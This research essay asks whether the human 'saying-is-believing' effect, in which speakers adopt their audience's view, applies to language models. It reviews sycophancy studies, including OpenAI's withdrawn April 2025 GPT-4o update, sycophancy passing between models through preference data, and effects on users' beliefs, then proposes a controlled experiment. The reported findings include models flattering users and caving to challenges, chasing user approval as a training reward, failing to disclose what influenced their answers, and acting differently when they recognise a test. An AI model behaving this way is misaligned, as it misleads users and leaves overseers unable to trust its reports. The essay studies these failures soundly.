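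Of the possible carriers, saved memory has the most direct evidence. The experiments show that a stored opinion can change answers in a later conversation. They didn't include a two-week wait, but a stored note doesn't fade, so the delay should matter only if the system deletes the note, updates it or fails to retrieve it. The process still differs from what happens to people, because it's more like reminding a speaker that Armin dislikes Michael each time they describe Michael. If another user asks the same question, the model won't have the note, so its answer should be unaffected.

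### Training on earlier answers

Training can affect every user, because it changes the model's weights. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

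The reward based on users' ratings was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI blamed their combined effect and thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse. It also saw cases where saved memories increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that they did so generally.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because the update had trained the model partly to win that approval. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

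This case shows that an effect of past conversations can outlast them. Ratings from some users helped shape the answers that other users received in new chats, until OpenAI replaced the weights. But the company described its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

The lasting change was also a tendency to agree, rather than an opinion. If users who dislike the air quality rules reward criticism of them, and users who like the rules reward praise, a model can earn approval from both groups by matching its answers to signs of the user's view. Its answer to someone who gives no view might not change. But if most of the people rating these answers dislike the rules, criticism will earn more reward overall, and the model might learn to criticise the rules to everyone.

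In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a tendency to agree passes from one model to another. They asked models 1,000 factual questions and then challenged the correct answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The open model OLMo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it.

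The training data contained pairs of answers, one for the model to prefer and one to reject. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Yet the data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, usually by pointing out something that the model had missed.

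To test whether the difference between the two teachers caused the increase, the researchers trained OLMo on only these pairs, and it then gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

This kind of training rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The researchers therefore compared each student model's behaviour with ln(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is how often the teacher behind the preferred answers gives in and s₂ is how often the other teacher does. This value is zero when the teachers are equally sycophantic, about 3.1 for the original pair and about −3.1 for the swapped pair. Across 15 combinations of teachers, ln(s₁/s₂) accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the students gave in.

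So a developer can't prevent the transfer just by deleting conversations in which a model flatters someone. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a detection method had little effect. The choice of teachers seems to matter more. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic when its developers drew preferred answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues retrained it with the two Qwen teachers, it became more than twice as sycophantic.

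These experiments don't establish whether a model trained to agree also changes its answers when the user gives no view. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model answered correctly before the challenge. A model could become far more likely to give in on those questions without changing its first answers, and the selection would have hidden any change in its first answers to other questions.

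Training a model on one kind of preference also doesn't necessarily change its related opinions. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to support teams from coastal American states and another to support teams from the South. They expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but the two copies gave mostly similar answers to nine political questions, with no clear lean either way. This evidence is only indirect because the researchers trained the preferences directly instead of using agreement with users.

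Training can thus make a model's agreeableness last. It is plausible, but not established, that training could also make a particular user's opinion last. Researchers could test this by training a model on conversations in which it agrees with users on one side of an issue, then asking it about that issue without stating a view.

### The user's own beliefs

The effect can outlast the conversation through the user's memory, even if the model retains nothing. In the human experiments, when speakers heard that Armin had recognised Michael from their description, they remembered Michael in line with that description. A chatbot's agreement might similarly make users feel that someone else has confirmed their view.

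The roles differ, though, because the model does the tuning and the user hears a view they already held. Speakers also learned from Armin's success only that their description had worked, while a chatbot may say outright that the user is right and give reasons.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agreement affects people in conflicts with others. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone in a conflict whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In a third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or not to.

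Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received the agreeing response and those who received the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
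| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test, but a shift of a full point on a seven-point scale is still substantial after one conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

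The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read supposedly neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people more certain and how much from criticism making them reconsider.

People also rated the agreeing responses as better and trusted the model more. In the first and third experiments, they were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This is the evidence for "dependence" in the title, but a stated intention to use a model again is much weaker than dependence in the ordinary sense.

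Trust was important in the Cologne experiments, but the evidence for its role here is mixed. People who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by its agreement. However, participants trusted advice supposedly from a person more than the same advice supposedly from an AI, yet the person's agreement did not influence them significantly more. If trust controlled the effect, we would expect it to have done so.

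*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political questions that involved 3,285 people and included a neutral comparison. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's view in one group and to challenge it in another, and gave it no special instructions in a third. A fourth group chatted about cats and dogs.

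The effects reported in Iyer (2025), *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, are small. The validating chatbot, which the researchers had deliberately made sycophantic, made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme.

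The third experiment tested whether people had responded to the validation or to the facts that came with it. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This result makes it less likely that agreement works like Armin's success. If a feeling of confirmation were enough, a chatbot that validated people without giving facts should have made their attitudes more extreme than one that disagreed with them. One-sided facts seem to matter more, so for the user who dislikes the air quality rules, an answer that mentions only the compliance spending may be more persuasive than one that calls the user perceptive.

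Sycophantic advice can move people away from the option they first favoured. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered people and offered more considerations in favour of their initial leaning, yet on average its advice moved them away from it. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. Even slanted advice may contain points that a person hadn't considered. However, the experiment concerned choices, and people can moderate a choice without becoming less sure of a political belief.

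Psychologists who measured shared reality in conversations between people found that those who experienced more of it felt closer to the other person and were more certain of their beliefs about what they had discussed, according to PsyPost. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that shared reality made them more certain.

Shared reality can only be inferred from the chatbot experiments. Cheng and colleagues measured trust, perceived objectivity and perceived closeness, which are related to it, but not whether people felt that they and the chatbot saw the conflict the same way. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that such a feeling can arise, using the case of Chail, a man whose companion chatbot, Sarai, affirmed his self-image and his mission to attack someone. The paper suggests that this made his delusion seem less like a private fantasy, but that is one philosopher's interpretation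 of an extreme case.

There is also little evidence on how long the effects last. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues measured beliefs around a single conversation, so their results are closer to a recall test after ten minutes than to one after two weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The change named in the title developed with repeated use, so the study doesn't show whether a belief strengthened by one conversation lasts without another.

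*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) also followed people for three weeks and counted how often they asked a chatbot to interpret or judge their personal lives. These requests rose significantly among people using the sycophantic chatbot (r = 0.62, p = .03), but they also rose with the balanced chatbot (r = 0.40) and the challenging one (r = 0.55). Although the sycophantic chatbot made people feel most understood, their requests didn't increase detectably faster than those of the other groups (p = .99 for the difference between trends).

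A lasting change in users' beliefs is therefore plausible, but these studies don't demonstrate it. If it does occur, a user could return with a stronger opinion, the memory system could store it, and the next answer may then agree more firmly. *Technological folie à deux* simulated part of this process with conversations in which a user suspects that colleagues deliberately left them out of a lunch. Paranoia increased on both sides, but the user was simulated and had biases such as a tendency to seek confirmation, whereas a real user might ask the colleagues about the lunch.

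## Which human findings should hold for language models, and how can they be tested?

Nobody seems to have published a full saying-is-believing experiment with a language model as the speaker. *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, the closest published work on audiences, adapted a human task from 1987. Models describing pictures of a city wrote more for readers who didn't know the city, as people do. The models were adjusting for what readers knew, so the result doesn't show whether a model would also describe the city more kindly to someone who loves it. Fayyaz and colleagues simulated the memory bias, but used images of digits and built the audience's influence into the program.

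Experiments designed for other purposes still give some idea of which human findings carry over to models.

| Human finding | What it predicts for models | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tune to audiences they don't trust | Answers move towards the user's view even if the user is no authority | A user's claimed expertise barely changed how often models agreed | Supported |
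| Knowing one person's attitude doesn't bias memory if the speaker never writes a message | The user's view has no effect on a later answer unless the model has written an earlier one | Models shift in their very first answer (Fu and colleagues), and a saved opinion shifts answers without the model's earlier reply (Bensal and colleagues) | Contradicted |
| The bias disappears if the audience fails to recognise the target | Later answers lose their slant after the user guesses wrong | Models often back down when a user objects, which is a different situation | Untested |
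| The bias is weaker after writing for an outsider | An answer written for an outsider has less influence on later ones | Some signs of in-group bias, but not after writing a message | Untested |
| After writing for two audiences with opposite views, people remember the target as the successful audience sees them | The model tunes to both users, then follows the one who recognised the target | Models tend to follow the more credible of two conflicting sources | Untested |
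| The bias can last for up to two weeks | The slant outlasts the chat | Nothing carries over to an empty context window, though saved notes can carry the user's opinion | Contradicted, unless something is saved |

The evidence on trust supports only the claim about tuning. People described Michael to suit a hairdressing trainee but largely didn't remember him that way, so trust mattered more for their memory than for their message. They may still need some interest in the audience to tune to it, since *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!* found that people didn't tune to a partner they found undesirable. Trust seems to matter earlier in models, because Shapira and colleagues found that a credible source moved a model's first answer more than an ordinary user did. A test of whether trust also affects what the model says later would have to allow for differences in the first answer,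 for example by using the carry-over ratio.

The findings about messages contradict each other less than they seem to. Even in people, a unanimous group of three could bias memory without a message. The human experiments also measured recall of a text, while most of the experiments on models measured opinions or answers. A model might give an opinion that suits the user and still reproduce a text accurately.

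We also can't count a model that backs down as evidence about failed communication, because a user who writes "That's wrong" has disagreed with the model. Armin hadn't disagreed with anyone when he failed to recognise Michael, and the student still knew whether Armin liked Michael.

The finding about outsiders is hard to apply to a model because it isn't obvious who its in-group would be. It may not be other AI systems, since AI judges marked down writing that carried an AI label. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) reports that ChatGPT favoured its in-group and authorities when outside statements influenced it, and did so more obviously than the smaller models Vicuna and Alpaca. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), AI agents mostly chose partners with similar beliefs, and when they chose differently, the stated reason was usually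 to have a balanced discussion. Neither result shows what a model would recall after writing for an outsider. A simple test would assign the model to one of two teams and have it write for a reader from its own team or the other one.

Training might give a model a bias that carries into new chats without saved notes. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that this kind of training also changed Llama, Qwen and Gemma models' results on other measures, such as whether they expected negative treatment. A researcher could train one copy of a model on favourable descriptions the model had written of someone, and another copy on unfavourable descriptions it had written of the same person, then ask both copies about that person in a new chat.

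### Adapting the experiment for a model

The human procedure needs only a few changes. The experimenter can use the developer's instructions to tell the model that a reader will try to pick out a man called Ruben from a group of 30 people, and to mention that this reader knows Ruben and either likes him or doesn't. The model reads six ambiguous passages about Ruben and describes him without giving his name. The reader, writing as the user, then guesses who it is.

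After an unrelated task, the developer asks the model to reproduce the passages as exactly as possible. Judges who don't know the reader's attitude score the description and the recollection from −5 to +5. In a separate copy of the chat, the developer asks for a decision instead, such as whether Ruben should lead a mountain tour, because memory and opinion do not always match.

In an ordinary chat, the user's opinion may run through the whole request. Here it takes up one sentence, so the researcher can delete it without changing anything else. Before the recall question, the researcher prepares four versions of the chat:

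- The reader's attitude and the model's description both stay.
- Only the attitude stays.
- Only the description stays.
- Neither stays.

To remove the description, the researcher replaces it with a neutral one so that the reader's guess still makes sense. In the version with neither the original description nor a statement of the reader's attitude, recall should be the same whether the reader liked Ruben or not. If it isn't, some other part of the chat must still reveal the reader's attitude.

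Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, have already used this kind of editing on much simpler answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each city. The model could then change its answer, sometimes after receiving made-up advice attributed to another model. In half the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

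Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the researchers told it that the first answer came from a different model, the rates were similar (33.2% when visible and 31.3% when hidden). The visible answer was only an "a" or "b", with no argument for it, so this is fairly good evidence that a model can give extra weight to an answer because it is supposedly its own.

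A further check tested whether Gemma was just copying by replacing its correct answer to an easy question, which of two numbers was even, with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of trials but abandoned its own correct answer in only 8.8%. It was therefore still using the question, although it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The experiment shows how to separate a text from its supposed author, although these answers weren't descriptions and no audience had influenced them. The Ruben experiment would need the model's description and another writer's, each shown once under the model's name and once under someone else's. The model has to write its description during the experiment, because models judge a text more favourably when they really wrote it and it appears as their own earlier turn, while just telling them they wrote it has little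 effect (Khullar, Hopkins et al., *Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026). The other writer's description should be as favourable or unfavourable as the model's, so that a difference in slant isn't mistaken for an effect of authorship.

### Success, failure and the wrong reader

The reader's guess provides the feedback. "That must be Ruben" means the description worked, and "Is it Tomas?" means it failed. A third version of the chat has no feedback.

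A model might react to failure simply because the feedback is negative. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal observer who weighs another model's advice by its stated accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect. If the slant in a model's recall of Ruben shrank after a wrong guess, this kind of overreaction could be the cause.

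A better test would copy the human experiment in which the memory bias disappeared after a message went to the wrong person. The developer would tell the model that the description had gone to someone else by mistake. If the model's bias also disappears, neither a bad description nor sensitivity to criticism explains the bias well.

It would also be worth varying who says that the guess was right. For people who wrote for an outsider, it mattered whether they heard this from the outsider or the experimenter. For models, it may make little difference whether the reader or the developer says it. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as the same answer returned by the tool itself, though this may not hold for feedback.

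The developer should ask the recall question and tell the model that the reader won't see the answer. Otherwise, the model could slant its answer because it is still writing for the reader. A finding of no difference is useful only if the model understood that the reader wouldn't see the answer, so Shapira and colleagues separately checked that their models knew who would see an answer and could use that information when it mattered. The Ruben experiment needs the same check.

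### Giving the model something to forget

A model that still has the passages about Ruben in its context can copy them. Perfect recall would therefore show very little, and the decision about the mountain tour could still be slanted.

Deleting the passages creates the opposite problem. If only an unfavourable description remains, a model that recalls Ruben unfavourably is reasonably using the only information it has. In the version with neither the attitude nor the description, the model would have nothing to recall.

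The researcher therefore needs to leave an incomplete record. Fayyaz and colleagues deleted a fixed percentage of each stored image at random, and a researcher could do the same with sentences from the passages. Replacing the passages with a summary would be closer to what happens in real products, because some software summarizes the older part of a chat when it gets too long for the context window. The model then has to work from the summary, which is the closest it comes to human forgetting within a chat.

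Comparing two kinds of summary would help locate the bias. A separate copy of the model could summarise the passages without being given any information about the reader, so that every chat gets the same neutral record. The model could also summarise the whole chat, including the reader's attitude and its own description. If recall is slanted only with the second summary, the slant probably entered when the model wrote it. If recall is slanted with both, the attitude or the description must have influenced how the model filled the gaps in the neutral record.

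Summarising repeatedly would lose more details. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT summarise a story and then repeatedly summarise its own summary. They measured how much information survived each step, for example whether details that fitted gender stereotypes lasted longer than those that didn't. For Ruben, a researcher could count how many favourable and unfavourable details survive each round for each kind of reader.

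The summaries also have to be consistent about naming sources. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) studied group decisions by AI agents, using a memory that listed every fact and the agents who had stated it. Although the facts always favoured the correct option by the same margin, a Qwen model chose it 21.0 percentage points more often when all the agents had the supporting facts than when those facts were private. Removing the agents' names reduced this difference to 7.2 points. A summary that says "the assistant described Ruben as reckless" might therefore have a different effect from an otherwise identical one that says "Ruben is reckless".

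### What would each explanation predict?

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model's descriptions average 1.5 for readers who like Ruben and −1.5 for readers who don't, a gap of 3 points. When the model later recalls him from a neutral summary, the gap is 1.5 points, so the carry-over ratio is 0.5. At least three explanations would fit this result.

If earlier text simply influences later output, any slanted text in the context window shifts the model's recollection toward that slant, no matter who wrote it. The reader's attitude might add 0.6 points to the gap, and the description might add 0.9.

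With self-attribution, the model gives extra weight to words it treats as its own. For example, the attitude might add 0.3 points, the text of the description another 0.4, and the fact that the model wrote it another 0.8.

If the model has something like shared reality, the attitude and the description each have little effect on their own, at 0.2 points. Most of the gap, 1.1 points, appears only when the model has written a description and its context shows both that the reader holds the same view and that the reader recognised Ruben.

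| What the model can see besides the neutral summary | Plain influence | Self-attribution | Shared reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and own description, reader recognised Ruben | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attitude only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Own description only | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attitude and someone else's description | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Attitude and own description, reader guessed wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
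| Own descriptions for two readers with opposite views, one of whom recognised Ruben | 0* | 0* | 1.1* |

*Difference in recall between chats where the reader who likes Ruben recognised him and chats where the reader who dislikes him did.

The standard experiment gives a gap of 1.5 whichever explanation is right. Showing that the attitude and the description each have an effect wouldn't distinguish plain influence from self-attribution either. Changing the description's author would, because the gap stays at 1.5 under plain influence but falls to 0.7 under self-attribution. Feedback can then distinguish self-attribution from shared reality, because self-attribution gives no particular reason to expect a model to rely less on its own description when the reader guesses wrong.

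Another test of shared reality uses two readers with opposite views. Under plain influence, the two descriptions should cancel out if they are equally slanted and the researcher varies their order. If the most recent text has more influence, the results will show an order effect. Under shared reality, the model should recall Ruben as the successful reader sees him. In the human version by Pinelli and colleagues, the difference was 0.67 points.

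The results probably won't match any one column exactly. Suppose a wrong guess reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.9. If this happens whether the model or someone else wrote the description, the model is probably responding to the wrong guess as evidence that the description is poor. If it happens only when the model wrote the description, that explanation is less likely, and the wrong-reader version can test whether criticism caused the reduction.

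Existing results favour different explanations. Cummins and colleagues found that an essay about Putin moved GPT-4o's ratings even when the user had supplied the essay. This fits plain influence, though Lehr and colleagues dispute this finding. The experiment on city latitudes fits self-attribution better. Neither experiment tested the kind of feedback that mattered for people, so shared reality hasn't been properly tested.

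The experiment should use many people like Ruben. A thousand chats about Ruben would give a precise result for him, but that result might depend on some detail of his passages. Suppose that changing the author reduces the gap by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the people described. With 60 people, the standard error is 1.5/√60, or about 0.19, so the average reduction is about four standard errors from zero. With 20 people, it is only about 2.4.

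### What if the model knows the experiment?

Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology. If a test reuses a study's passages about a man named Michael who has climbed Mt. McKinley and clips coupons, both the passages and the study's results may be in the model's training text. The model could then give the answers that participants are known to give.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much naming an experiment changes a model's behaviour. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge which of three lines matches another. The answer is obvious, but several of the experimenter's helpers, posing as participants, have already given the same wrong answer. About a third of people's answers follow the group.

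In Bose's version, the model answered after seeing a transcript in which scripted participants gave the wrong answer. Some prompts called the task a replication of the Asch experiment, while others presented it as an ordinary group task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, conformed in less than 1% of trials with either kind of prompt.

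The larger model had not misjudged the lines. Some of its answers gave the correct length and then stated that it was following the group. If Bose had run only the named version, gpt-oss-120B would have looked far more conformist than people.

Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. Naming the experiment then raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B from 0% to 39.2%, so the effect was weaker with unfamiliar material but still substantial. Telling the model that it was in an Asch replication may have worked as an instruction to act like a typical participant. Bose didn't test whether a wrong name would have a different effect, or whether hints would be enough without the name.

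The danger is greater for the Ruben experiment because the published results include the effect of feedback. A model trained on accounts of the Cologne study may produce slanted recall when the reader recognises Ruben and balanced recall when the reader doesn't, which would match the shared reality column even if the model were only reproducing the literature. Recognising the test could also hide a real effect, if it makes the model recall the passages more accurately than it otherwise would.

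### Controls for recognition

The prompts shouldn't name the experiment or mention psychology, memory bias or participants, and the task should look like something a product might do, such as writing short profiles for a guessing game. A second version could name the saying-is-believing effect, and a third could give the wrong name, for example by calling the task a study of conformity. If the pattern of answers changes with the name, the model is probably acting out what the name suggests.

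The tests also need new passages, with different behaviours as well as a different name. In one of Bose's tests, the prompt told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. When the prompt also named the experiment, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols. This difference suggests that the model was drawing on what it had learned in training about the original experiment, although in some tests it also made more mistakes on the symbols than on the lines when no group was present.

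New material isn't enough if the prompt still names the effect. Bose also tested framing, where people tend to prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. Naming the experiment raised the difference between the gain and loss wordings in how often gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option. The difference rose from 2 to 62 percentage points in the well-known story and from 2 to 79 points in a new one. The model may know the general pattern well enough to apply it to a new story. Bose used only one story of each kind, so it is unclear whether new material generally makes the effect larger.

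Invented material can also make a model's answer depend more on a cue in the prompt. In a test of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, the number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimate when the model could recall the answer, but the estimate nearly matched the number when the quantity was invented. Bose notes that this may be reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. The same could happen with Ruben if the summary keeps too little of the passages, so the researcher should check that a model given neither the attitude nor the description can still give a balanced account of him.

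Each part of the experiment also needs several wordings. Du and colleagues found that models follow a claim more often when the user puts it as a command than as a tentative remark. The developer could say that the reader "isn't keen on Ruben", "has never got on with him" or "was glad when he left", and the feedback could be just as varied. A result that holds for only one wording is better evidence about that wording than about the effect of audiences.

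A researcher could ask the model afterwards whether it recognised the experiment, much as psychologists ask participants what they suspected. Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 people, about a fifth of their participants, after such a check. A model's denial is weak evidence, however. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models report what influenced their answers. An answer key in the developer's instructions influenced GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini in 22 cases, and neither model mentioned it in any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more accurate about the answer key but acknowledged only 8% of the suggestions that had influenced its answers.

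A more informative test would be to give a fresh copy of the model the procedure and ask what people usually do at each stage. If the copy predicts that a wrong guess removes the bias, the same pattern in the experiment could come from the model's knowledge of the literature. If the copy predicts wrongly and the model still behaves as people do, that explanation becomes less likely. The versions with a deleted attitude or a changed author are particularly useful here because no human experiment has deleted a participant's memory of either, so the model can't repeat a published result.

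Refusals can also distort the results, particularly when the reader belongs to another group. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. The model refused in 10.0% to 23.8% of trials, depending on the version, when it had no assigned personality, and in at most 4.4% when it had an agreeable or disagreeable one. If a model more often refuses to describe Ruben for an outsider who dislikes him, the remaining descriptions may come from the mildest cases, and the researcher could mistake this for a weaker bias.
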